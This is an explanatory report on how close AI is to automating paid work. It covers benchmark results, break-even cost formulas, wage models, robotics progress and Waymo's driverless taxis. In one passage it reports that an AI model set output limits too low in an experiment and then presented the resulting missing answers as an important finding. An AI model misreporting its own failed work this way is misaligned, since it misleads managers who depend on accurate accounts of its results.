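AI shows signs of progress on parts of Ho's tasks. His trial article had faulty graphs, but Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step and dropped it from the test. AI has also become better at operating ordinary programs, which the publishing task requires. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

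If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay near 65% for years even as its staff hand over more and more of their work to AI.

### What a rubric score of 65% means

On a 20-item rubric, a score of 65% means the work satisfies 13 items and fails 7. It doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to use or that the machine cuts the time needed by 65%. The failures might be small formatting slips, or one might be a mistake that undermines the conclusion.

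Hong and colleagues describe a mistake of the second kind. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Its report might satisfy many items on a rubric, but a manager who trusted it would be misled about the models' abilities.

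The items AI satisfies are also likely to be the easier ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Going from 65% to 100% could therefore take much more progress than reaching 65% did.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, measures both partial credit and finished work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra has a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (73.1% against 71.6%) but passes slightly fewer tasks (42.6% against 43.4%). Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra satisfied every criterion in 31% of attempts on a test of reasoning about professional documents.

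An imperfect draft can still be useful if its faults are easy to find and fix. A designer can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered and decide whether to keep it. A faulty experiment is harder to check, because someone has to examine the set-up to discover that the finding is false, and that may require much of the expertise needed to run the experiment properly.

### Why the tests disagree

Even within February 2026, results ranged from three failures out of three to wins or ties in 74% of comparisons, so the spread does not come from comparing old models with new ones. The table also includes APEX-Agents, another test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

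| Test | Average time for a person | Information supplied | Usual output | Who decides | Best result, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what is needed | Text and office files | Professionals comparing with human work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than is needed | Text | AI checking a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what is needed | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Evaluators comparing with human work | 4% |
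| Ho's three tasks | Two hours to several days | Source material and examples | Website, article, web pages | Ho, as the user | None of three |

Task length doesn't seem to explain the differences between these results. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of all, and the best model passed only 30% of them. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. AI can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons, which measure AI by the length of task it can complete, work better for programming than for this mixture of projects.

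AI systems score low on APEX-Agents partly because they have to work out which context matters. Mercor, which developed the test, mixes the relevant documents with duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. It also used AI to make the tasks harder, which lowers scores for a reason unrelated to real offices. Missing context probably hurt Ho's article too, because his preferences as a writer were not all written down. It can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the brief and files contain everything the system needs.

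The low scores there probably have more to do with file formats and computer use. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing code. Many freelance projects require a 3D model or an edited video, and checking the result means opening it in a specialised program and looking at it from several angles. Brand and Burnham note that the test computers ran Linux, on which Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work, so the models had to use weaker substitutes. A freelancer limited to those substitutes might also produce worse work. The gap may therefore reflect both the tools on the test computers and a real weakness in visual work.

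GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with one professional's, but they set different standards. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and the work has to be good enough for a client to accept, while a GDPval grader only has to prefer one document to another. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how OpenAI encouraged graders to think like paying customers and not judge by appearance. Epoch's standard is stricter than either, because one important failing is enough to send the work back.

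The strict grading also means that a human would probably not score 100% on the Remote Labor Index, because a second, equally skilled freelancer would sometimes do a slightly worse job than the first. Without results from a second group of freelancers, nobody can say how far Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is from the human level.

AI companies may also train their models towards a test, which Hong and colleagues compare to preparing a school student for one particular exam. GDPval is more vulnerable to this than the Remote Labor Index, because OpenAI has published all 220 tasks it uses for grading, while only 10 of the Index's 240 projects are public. The fact that the GDPval tasks are public doesn't mean any company trained on them. A company could also raise its model's score by training it on similar spreadsheets and reports, which would make the model more useful for that work but leave the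 score a poor guide to how well it does other work.

### From test scores to "most tasks"

AI now proves famous open theorems, but it still fails some routine office work. In Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent receives an ordinary request at a small simulated company with its own inbox, spreadsheets and customer records, and Zapier grades only the data that the agent leaves behind. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on the human resources tasks, at 43%. How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Forecasters also need tests of ordinary tasks, because a mathematical breakthrough is not evidence that AI can already do most work that looks easier.

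In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, which develops benchmarks itself, matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks in O*NET. They cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and only 208 of 923 occupations have any task with at least five test questions. The true coverage is somewhat higher, because Mercor counted only public benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered. Even so, nobody has measured AI against professionals on most O*NET tasks, many of which involve physical work that the tests above exclude.

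A high average also doesn't show how reliable AI is on each task. GDPval's 74% could mean that AI always does 74% of the tasks as well as a professional and always fails at the rest, or that it succeeds on each task about three times in four. In the first case an employer could hand over most of the tasks, while in the second someone would need to check every result. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and finding out requires having AI attempt the same task repeatedly.

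Testing AI against the strictest definitions of AGI requires still more detail. The LEAP panel's 90% threshold applies to each office occupation separately, but GDPval's graded set has only five tasks per occupation. An AI that could do only 70% of an occupation's tasks would have about a 17% chance of succeeding on all five if they were picked at random.

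## When a machine is cheaper than a worker

An AI that scores well on a test like GDPval can still cost more than a worker, because someone usually has to check its work, redo whatever fails and pay for the mistakes that slip through. With those costs included, an AI that costs $5 per attempt can be more expensive than a professional who charges $200.

### The break-even formula

Suppose an employer lets AI try a task first and asks a person to do it from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Whether this saves money depends on six quantities:

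- *h*, the cost of having a person do the task
- *a*, the cost of one AI attempt
- *c*, the cost of checking the result
- *p*, the probability that the checker accepts it
- *q*, the probability of an error that nobody notices
- *D*, the damage such an error does

Giving the task straight to a person costs h. Trying AI first costs a + c for the attempt and the check, plus h in the share of cases (1 − p) where the result fails, plus an average of qD for hidden errors. The AI-first route is cheaper if a + c + (1 − p)h + qD < h, which simplifies to

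a + c + qD < p × h

The left side is the extra expense of trying AI, and the right side is the labour it saves on average.

If a task costs $200 when a person does it, and an AI attempt costs $5 plus $40 to check, AI saves money when the checker accepts more than 22.5% of its results (45 ÷ 200), ignoring hidden errors. A 2% chance of an unnoticed error that costs $5,000 adds an average of $100 per task and raises the break-even point to 72.5% (145 ÷ 200).

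The price of the AI hardly matters here. Even if attempts were free, the two break-even points would fall only to 20% and 70%. Halving the cost of the check would lower them further, to 12.5% and 62.5%.

The formula assumes that people never make hidden errors, which biases it in their favor. If the professional makes a $5,000 mistake 1% of the time, the true cost of using them averages $250, and AI needs a success rate of only 58% to compete.

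### GDPval with checking included

In their GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of this formula that leaves out hidden errors. They estimated that the average task in the graded set takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361. Assessing an AI's result takes a second professional 109 minutes and costs $86. GPT-5's attempts were 90 times faster than the professional's work and 474 times cheaper, at about 76 cents each.

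Most of that advantage disappears once someone has to check the work and redo what fails. Patwardhan and colleagues put GPT-5's win rate at 39%, so trying it first costs $0.76 for the model, $86 for the check and, 61% of the time, $361 for a professional to redo the task, or about $307 on average. A professional working alone costs 1.18 times as much and takes 1.12 times as long. In the table, a figure below 1 means AI makes the work more expensive.

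| Model | Win rate | Cost advantage, AI alone | One attempt, then a person | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times | 0.90 times | 0.53 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times | 1.06 times | 1.22 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times | 1.13 times | 1.47 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times | 1.18 times | 1.63 times |

GPT-4o costs the least per attempt but is the only model that loses money, because it falls short of the break-even rate of about 24%. GPT-5 costs roughly ten times as much per attempt and saves the most.

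The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, at an average cost of (a + c) ÷ p. This formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but a model that misunderstands a request once may well misunderstand it again.

Checking also limits how much a better model can save. Even if every result passed, the professional would cost only about 4.2 times as much as the model, because each check costs $86. GPT-5.2 Pro later won or tied 74% of the time. At that rate, the work would cost about half as much as the professional's, assuming attempts still cost very little.

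In some ways, this comparison makes AI look worse than it is. Supervisors often review a professional's work too, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't count that cost. They also use median wages, although their professionals were more experienced than most. And they count even a usable result as a failure if the grader preferred the human's version. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of verdicts were worse. An employer satisfied with acceptable work might therefore keep about 82% of GPT-5's results, which would make the work 2.4 times cheaper.

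The biggest omission in the other direction is the cost of disasters. About 3% of the verdicts on the losing work, equivalent to nearly 2% of all attempts, were "catastrophic", a category for results such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task, so if reviewers missed all of these failures, average damage of about $3,000 per failure would cancel the saving.

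### Fixed costs and computer vision

An employer also has to fit the system to the workplace, which can mean connecting it to company records, testing it and keeping it up to date. For physical work, the machine itself is another cost. If these fixed costs come to F and the system handles n tasks over its lifetime, the condition becomes

a + c + qD + F/n < p × h

With the earlier figures and a success rate of 60%, AI saves $75 per task before counting hidden errors and fixed costs. At that rate, a $150,000 installation recovers its cost after 2,000 tasks. A large insurer might process that many claims in a week, while a small office might need more than ten years.

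*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified 414 tasks in US businesses that computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, could do. The researchers asked workers how accurate a replacement would have to be, then compared the five-year cost of a system that accurate with the pay of the people doing the task. Their prices date from 2022 and 2023, when a company that wanted software to inspect things usually had to train a system for the purpose.

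One example in the study is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their effort checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Engineering the system would cost $1.765 million at the start, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Together, these costs equal about $630,000 a year at the study's 5% discount rate. The bakery would have to be more than 40 times larger to break even, even without counting the cost of data or computing.

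Svanberg and colleagues found that the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for all vision tasks exposed to automation. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the figure rose only to 49%. A company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if one system per task could serve the whole economy, 88% would be worth automating.

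Sharing a system that widely is difficult because a vendor has to win over thousands of companies and get access to their private images. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected falling costs to do more to spread automation, though slowly. If system costs fell by half every year, about half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, and some would still be cheaper by hand in 2042. If they fell by 10% a year, people would still do most of it in 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a burst of automation where it already saves money, followed by a slower spread that depends on lower costs or new business models.

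These results are a poor guide to 2026. The $1.765 million comes from a single case study of a project that made predictions from time series, not images. More importantly, the study assumes that most tasks need a specially trained system. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged that language models carry over from one setting to another more easily than vision models. If a general-purpose model can do a job after reading a page of instructions, much of the fixed cost disappears, and the 88% figure becomes more relevant than the 23%. Firms would still have to pay to connect the model to each workplace and find out whether it can be trusted there.

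### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as a yes-or-no decision. A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), modeled companies as choosing how much of each task to automate. It found that partial automation is often cheapest, because the cost of accuracy rises steeply as a system approaches perfection.

The researchers used entropy, a measure of how uncertain an answer is, to estimate how much labour an imperfect system saves. If AI narrows twenty possible faults in a product to two, the inspector has less to decide and needs less time.

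An invented example shows why stopping partway can pay. A company spends $100,000 a year on a task and can choose between four systems:

| Share of labour saved | Yearly cost of system | Net saving | Net saving if ten firms share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $58,000 |
| 80% | $35,000 | $45,000 | $76,500 |
| 95% | $60,000 | $35,000 | $89,000 |
| 100% | $120,000 | −$20,000 | $88,000 |

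A company on its own does best at 80% automation, and full automation would lose money. If ten firms share the system, each does best at 95%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of computer vision. When single firms used their own systems, about 11% of the pay for exposed tasks was worth automating, and most of the savings came from partial automation. When many firms shared a system, that figure rose sharply, and firms that adopted it automated most of the task. The two models calculate labour savings differently, so the drop from the earlier 23% estimate to 11% doesn't mean automation has become less attractive.

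Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation, but this depends on how far costs fall. At a twentieth of the original prices in the table, full automation saves $94,000 and the 95% system $92,000, so the human would lose the last 5% of the work too. Partial automation lasts only where the final improvements in accuracy remain expensive compared with wages or are impossible at any price.

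### Checking as the limit

In the examples above, checking costs far more than the AI attempt. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this imbalance to grow until human checking limits how much useful work AI can do. In their theoretical model, computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They divide work into four zones:

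| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

This would explain why chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code became popular first. A user can judge a picture in seconds, but might need days to judge a market analysis that an agent prepared overnight.

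Companies may respond by not checking AI work at all. Suppose an unchecked AI result costs $5, compared with $200 for a person's work, and has a 10% chance of causing $5,000 in damage. Its full expected cost is $505, so using it is more wasteful than paying the person. But if customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, the company's own expected cost is $55, and it saves money by using the unchecked result. Catalini and colleagues call the hidden cost to others a "Trojan Horse" externality and recommend liability rules that make companies pay for it.

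They also worry that people who can check AI's work will become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over first, and senior staff who write down what they know help to train their own replacements. Using AI to check AI is a risky shortcut because both may miss the same errors, as the overly generous AI judge on the Remote Labor Index suggests.

The gap between automating and checking grows largely because the model ties checking to human time, which isn't true of all work. A computer can test whether a program gives the right outputs or whether two sets of accounts match, and these checks cost almost nothing. Companies can also check only one result in ten, which would cut the average cost of checking from $40 to $4 per task.

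Sampling is safe only if the company already knows that errors are rare, and finding that out takes many full checks. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 checks in a row without an error. At $40 each, those checks cost $12,000, and a new model may require another round. A large company can spread this cost over many tasks, which also gives it an advantage.

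### Cheaper answers and longer jobs

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found that the cost of a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years at that rate.

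In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science exam, for about 30 cents per question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop in price at roughly 725-fold.

An employer buys finished work, though, and the computing cost of a finished task is

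cost per task = price per token × tokens used

Providers charge for each token, a short piece of text, that a model reads or writes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, over 2025 and 2026, the price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the price fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

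A 52% fall means prices roughly halve each year, far less than Roodman's 13-fold drop. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu tracks posted token prices across the market. Zhu's figure is also fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by about two-thirds.

Agents use 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models use in ordinary chat and code reasoning, according to a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reported by Quartz (2026). An agent plans, uses a tool, looks at the result and plans again, and it may reread the whole record of its work at each step. If it does, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 50 steps require about 1.3 million tokens of reading, although providers often charge less for text the model has already processed. Even if token prices fell 13-fold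 per year, offsetting a 1,000-fold increase in token use would take more than two and a half years.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks depended on more expensive models. Tasks that AI learned to do well a year or two ago are therefore becoming almost free, while those it has only just learned to do can still cost a lot.

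The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of the cost of difficult work in 2026. Freelancers earned about $22 an hour on its projects ($630 for 28.9 hours, on average). Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July. If it used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project cost about $949, or $33 per hour of human work replaced. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, which would reduce the cost to $363 per accepted project, or about $13 an hour, with the same budget and token prices.

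These figures leave out the cost of checking the work. By the break-even formula, Fable 5.2 would save an average of $260 in freelance fees per project (0.413 × $630). Subtracting the $150 for the attempt leaves $110 for checking. But on a project at the median price of $200, Fable 5.2 would save only $83 on average, so an attempt that used the full $150 would lose money.

### When computing is scarce

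The price of computing can also change. If chips are in short supply, buyers bid up the price until it matches what computing earns in its most valuable use. People may then keep doing a task that AI does better, because the computing is worth more elsewhere. This is an example of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker, company or country should do what it gives up least to do.

Suppose an AI system and a person can both analyse drug candidates and answer letters from customers. The system is faster at both:

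| | Analyses per hour | Letters per hour | Analyses given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

If a company needs ten letters an hour, the person can write them all while the system does ten analyses. If the system wrote the letters instead, it would need half an hour, and the two together would complete only six analyses. The company therefore gets more done when the person writes the letters, even though the system writes them faster.

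Comparing prices gives the same result. If an analysis is worth $10, an hour of scarce computing can earn $100, and each letter the system writes costs $5 in lost analyses. The person writes ten letters an hour, so hiring them is cheaper at any wage below $50. The system is better at writing letters but more expensive, so this task would fail the cost test for high-level machine intelligence. The task could pass later because more chips became available, even if the AI had not improved.

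Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to a November 2026 overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

An agent that runs day and night works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. The frontier agents could therefore supply as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time workers, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. This comparison is rough, because an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does. It still suggests that there will not be enough capacity to use the best models for every office task by 2027, even if they can do them all.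 But Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing can also support more agent work.

### How far wages could fall

Comparative advantage gives people something to do, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. In the example, the person can't earn more than $50 an hour, because half an hour of computing does the same work for that price. If computing became plentiful and its price fell from $100 to $4 an hour, the limit would drop to $2, even though the person would still have a comparative advantage in letters.

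Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, develops this into a model of a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing keeps growing. The total amount of any kind of work is

work done = human labour + computing used ÷ α

where α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. People earn the most by doing the work that saves the most computing. In the example, α is 0.5 system-hours for letters and 0.1 for analyses, so the person should write letters. The limit on the wage is the value of a unit of computing multiplied by the highest α among the tasks that the person can do, here $100 × 0.5. People may keep some work that the economy can grow without, but they earn even less than this limit there, since otherwise it would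 pay to automate that work too.

As computing grows, total output grows with it while wages stay below the limit. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid to workers, therefore falls towards zero. It can't exceed

human computing ÷ (machine computing + human computing)

where human computing is what it would take to replace everyone's work. Restrepo estimates the world's current computing at 10²¹ operations per second and uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. For eight billion people, even the low figure gives 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times what machines have now. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, machines would need over nine years to draw level, and about 17 years with the high figure. These are loose numbers, because an AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job. They show that the vanishing labour share is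 a long-run result, which could be far off even after AI is able to do everything.

Restrepo also argues that workers would earn, on average, at least as much as they did before any automation. Suppose 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, producing as much as before. If they had been earning less than that elsewhere in the economy, the move would increase total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already put everyone to their best use.

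The argument rests on the assumption that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with AI for them and might not be able to afford its old way of working. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion* that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of automation and could still lose from having more.

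Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes scarce resources the centre of its argument. It uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L) and capital such as factories and roads (K). With illustrative exponents, the formula is

output = A × L^0.6 × K^0.4

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its old level. But if production also depends on land, with an exponent of 0.1 on land and 0.3 on capital, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital still lowers the wage by 21%, because land can't grow. Technology then has to improve by about 26% to restore the wage.

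The essay suggests that better technology may keep wages up for many years, but expects progress to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. The essay's guess is about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years of January 2025, and a two in three chance within 100 years. The formula shows how wages could fall that low, but the probabilities are personal judgments that don't follow from it.

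Low wages wouldn't have to mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have income from sources such as investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion depends on who owns the computing power. In Restrepo's model, its owners receive almost all income, so everyone else would rely on transfers or a share of that ownership.

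How suddenly wages change depends on whether computing or know-how is the main constraint. In Restrepo's model, if computing is scarce, each worker's tasks are automated gradually, starting with those that need the least computing, and wages move smoothly. If computing is plentiful, AI takes over each task as soon as it learns to do it, and people's pay drops at once when their last task is automated. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper as it has. What a dollar buys in microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have more than made up for this slowdown so far, with gains for language models between 2014 and 2023 equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. If those gains also slow, some tasks could remain cheaper for people to do for years after AI has learned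 to do them.

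## Work that needs hands, bodies and presence

Machines can do all paid tasks only once they can do the kind that takes them longest to master, so a forecast date for all tasks can't be earlier than one for computer-based tasks alone. Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 50% chance of mastering computer-based tasks by 2040 and a 50% chance of mastering physical tasks by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%.

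Automating physical work also has its own delays. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that companies can copy software but have to manufacture robots. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about robotics and AGI in separate survey waves.

### How much work is physical

In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), Dingel and Neiman used O*NET's surveys to rule out occupations that require activities such as working outdoors every day or operating vehicles. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of wages, entirely from home.

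Jobs that can't be done from home account for 63% of jobs and 54% of wages. These figures overstate the share of work that is physical, because nurses and shop managers also spend hours on records and schedules. Still, a machine that could do only the jobs that can be done from home would cover less than half of wages. To do most work, measured by wages, it would also have to do some of the desk work or physical work in the other jobs.

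### What robots can and can't do

Epoch AI reviewed what autonomous robots could do in 2026, task by task. The review excludes robots that follow a script or have a human operator, which rules out most industrial robots in use today.

| Task | Stage | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | In commercial use | Close to human speed, over 99% reliable according to roboticists | Fixed arm in an area without people |
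| Sorting packages | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate for an hour, four times slower than a person | Other kinds of package |
| Folding laundry | Works in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Full range of clothing |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the laboratory | Robots have loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces separately | The whole job |
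| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Tools and varied parts |

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that make the robots, often in short, edited videos. Long runs and work for paying customers are more convincing. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate, and then over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. But one napkin or towel is nearly identical to the next, unlike the items in a household's laundry.

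The best-supported recent improvement is in how robots learn. Developers increasingly start with a foundation model, already trained on large and varied data, and then train it further on a specific task. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with training a separate model for each task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

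Perception and dexterity have improved too, though mostly in narrow settings. Amazon's Vulcan, the warehouse arm in the table's first row, adjusts its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. In one laboratory paper, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, but took 27 seconds each time. Connecting flexible cables inside a cramped computer case is much harder, and Epoch AI found no robot that had attempted the full job.

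Unfamiliar places and objects remain the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, trained a model on data from about 104 homes and reports that the model can tidy bedrooms it has never seen, although it often fails on the first try. The company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks, such as using a key, even after practice on those tasks. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step job only about 60% of the time.

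A lack of training data may be holding robots back. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says the speed of progress will depend partly on the supply of high-quality data. Some researchers doubt that more data will be enough. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls that premise "fundamentally flawed". The same summary reports an early sign of progress, in which a newer Physical Intelligence model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had trained it to do.

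Hardware sets other limits. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. A 24-hour napkin run also gives little evidence of how often motors and fingers will need replacing over several years. Vulcan avoids much of the safety problem by working away from people, but a robot that helps a patient out of bed can't do that.

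Techstrong (2026) reports that makers shipped 13,318 humanoid robots in 2025, but concludes that the industry "is scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor". Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how much work robots do.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is among the most advanced kinds of robot work, partly because small errors matter less in navigation than in handling objects. Epoch AI notes that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

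Driverless taxis took much longer to arrive than their developers promised. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, usually with a safety driver in the car, and began offering the public rides without one in October 2020. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver.

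By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but other researchers can repeat it because it uses crashes the company must report to the federal government. Some of the figures depend on adjustments, such as Waymo's assumption that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would fall to 74%.

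A more important limit is that the benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones, while the definition of HLMI compares machines with human workers. Professional taxi drivers might be safer than average. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance, too few for a precise comparison of deaths.

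The evidence on cost is much weaker. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. But a fare shows what passengers will pay, and Waymo could be charging more or less than a ride costs to provide.

Costs are hard to reduce partly because robotaxis drive many miles without passengers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from California's regulator to show that 47.9% of Waymo's miles there in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The cars drove 33.3 million miles to provide 4.08 million rides, or 8.2 miles per ride, while the average passenger travelled 4.25 miles. If every mile costs the same, each ride cost about 22% more to provide than in the previous quarter.

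Driverless taxis still need some human labour. Waymo's remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. The company also needs cheaper cars. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes a new model, the Ojai, as part of a move towards profitability, but only about 300 were in commercial service in August.

Use of Waymo's robotaxis has grown quickly from a small base. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that rides rose from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. In September 2026, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities. Expansion depends on regulatory approval as well as engineering, and California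 did not approve service across 18 counties until August.

Waymo's cars were safer than the average driver before they were clearly cheaper, and most US cities still don't have them. Taxi rides in Phoenix have already been automated if the standard is safety, but not if it is lower cost or nationwide use.

### The cost of a robot hour

The cost of a robot depends on how long it lasts, how much it works and how often it needs help:

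cost per robot hour = P ÷ (L × H) + M ÷ H + W ÷ N

P is the robot's purchase price, L its lifetime in years, H its working hours per year, M its yearly cost of maintenance and energy, W the hourly cost of a supervisor, and N the number of robots per supervisor. Dividing the result by the robot's speed relative to a person gives the cost of the work a person does in an hour.

Epoch AI lists the Figure 03 humanoid at $130,000 and 1X's Neo at $20,000. The research firm IDTechEx forecasts that the average humanoid will cost about $37,000 by 2030, down from about $114,700 in 2024, according to ITWeb. The table combines these prices with invented but plausible assumptions that each robot lasts four years and works 4,000 hours a year, that maintenance and energy cost 15% of the price annually, and that a supervisor costs $30 an hour.

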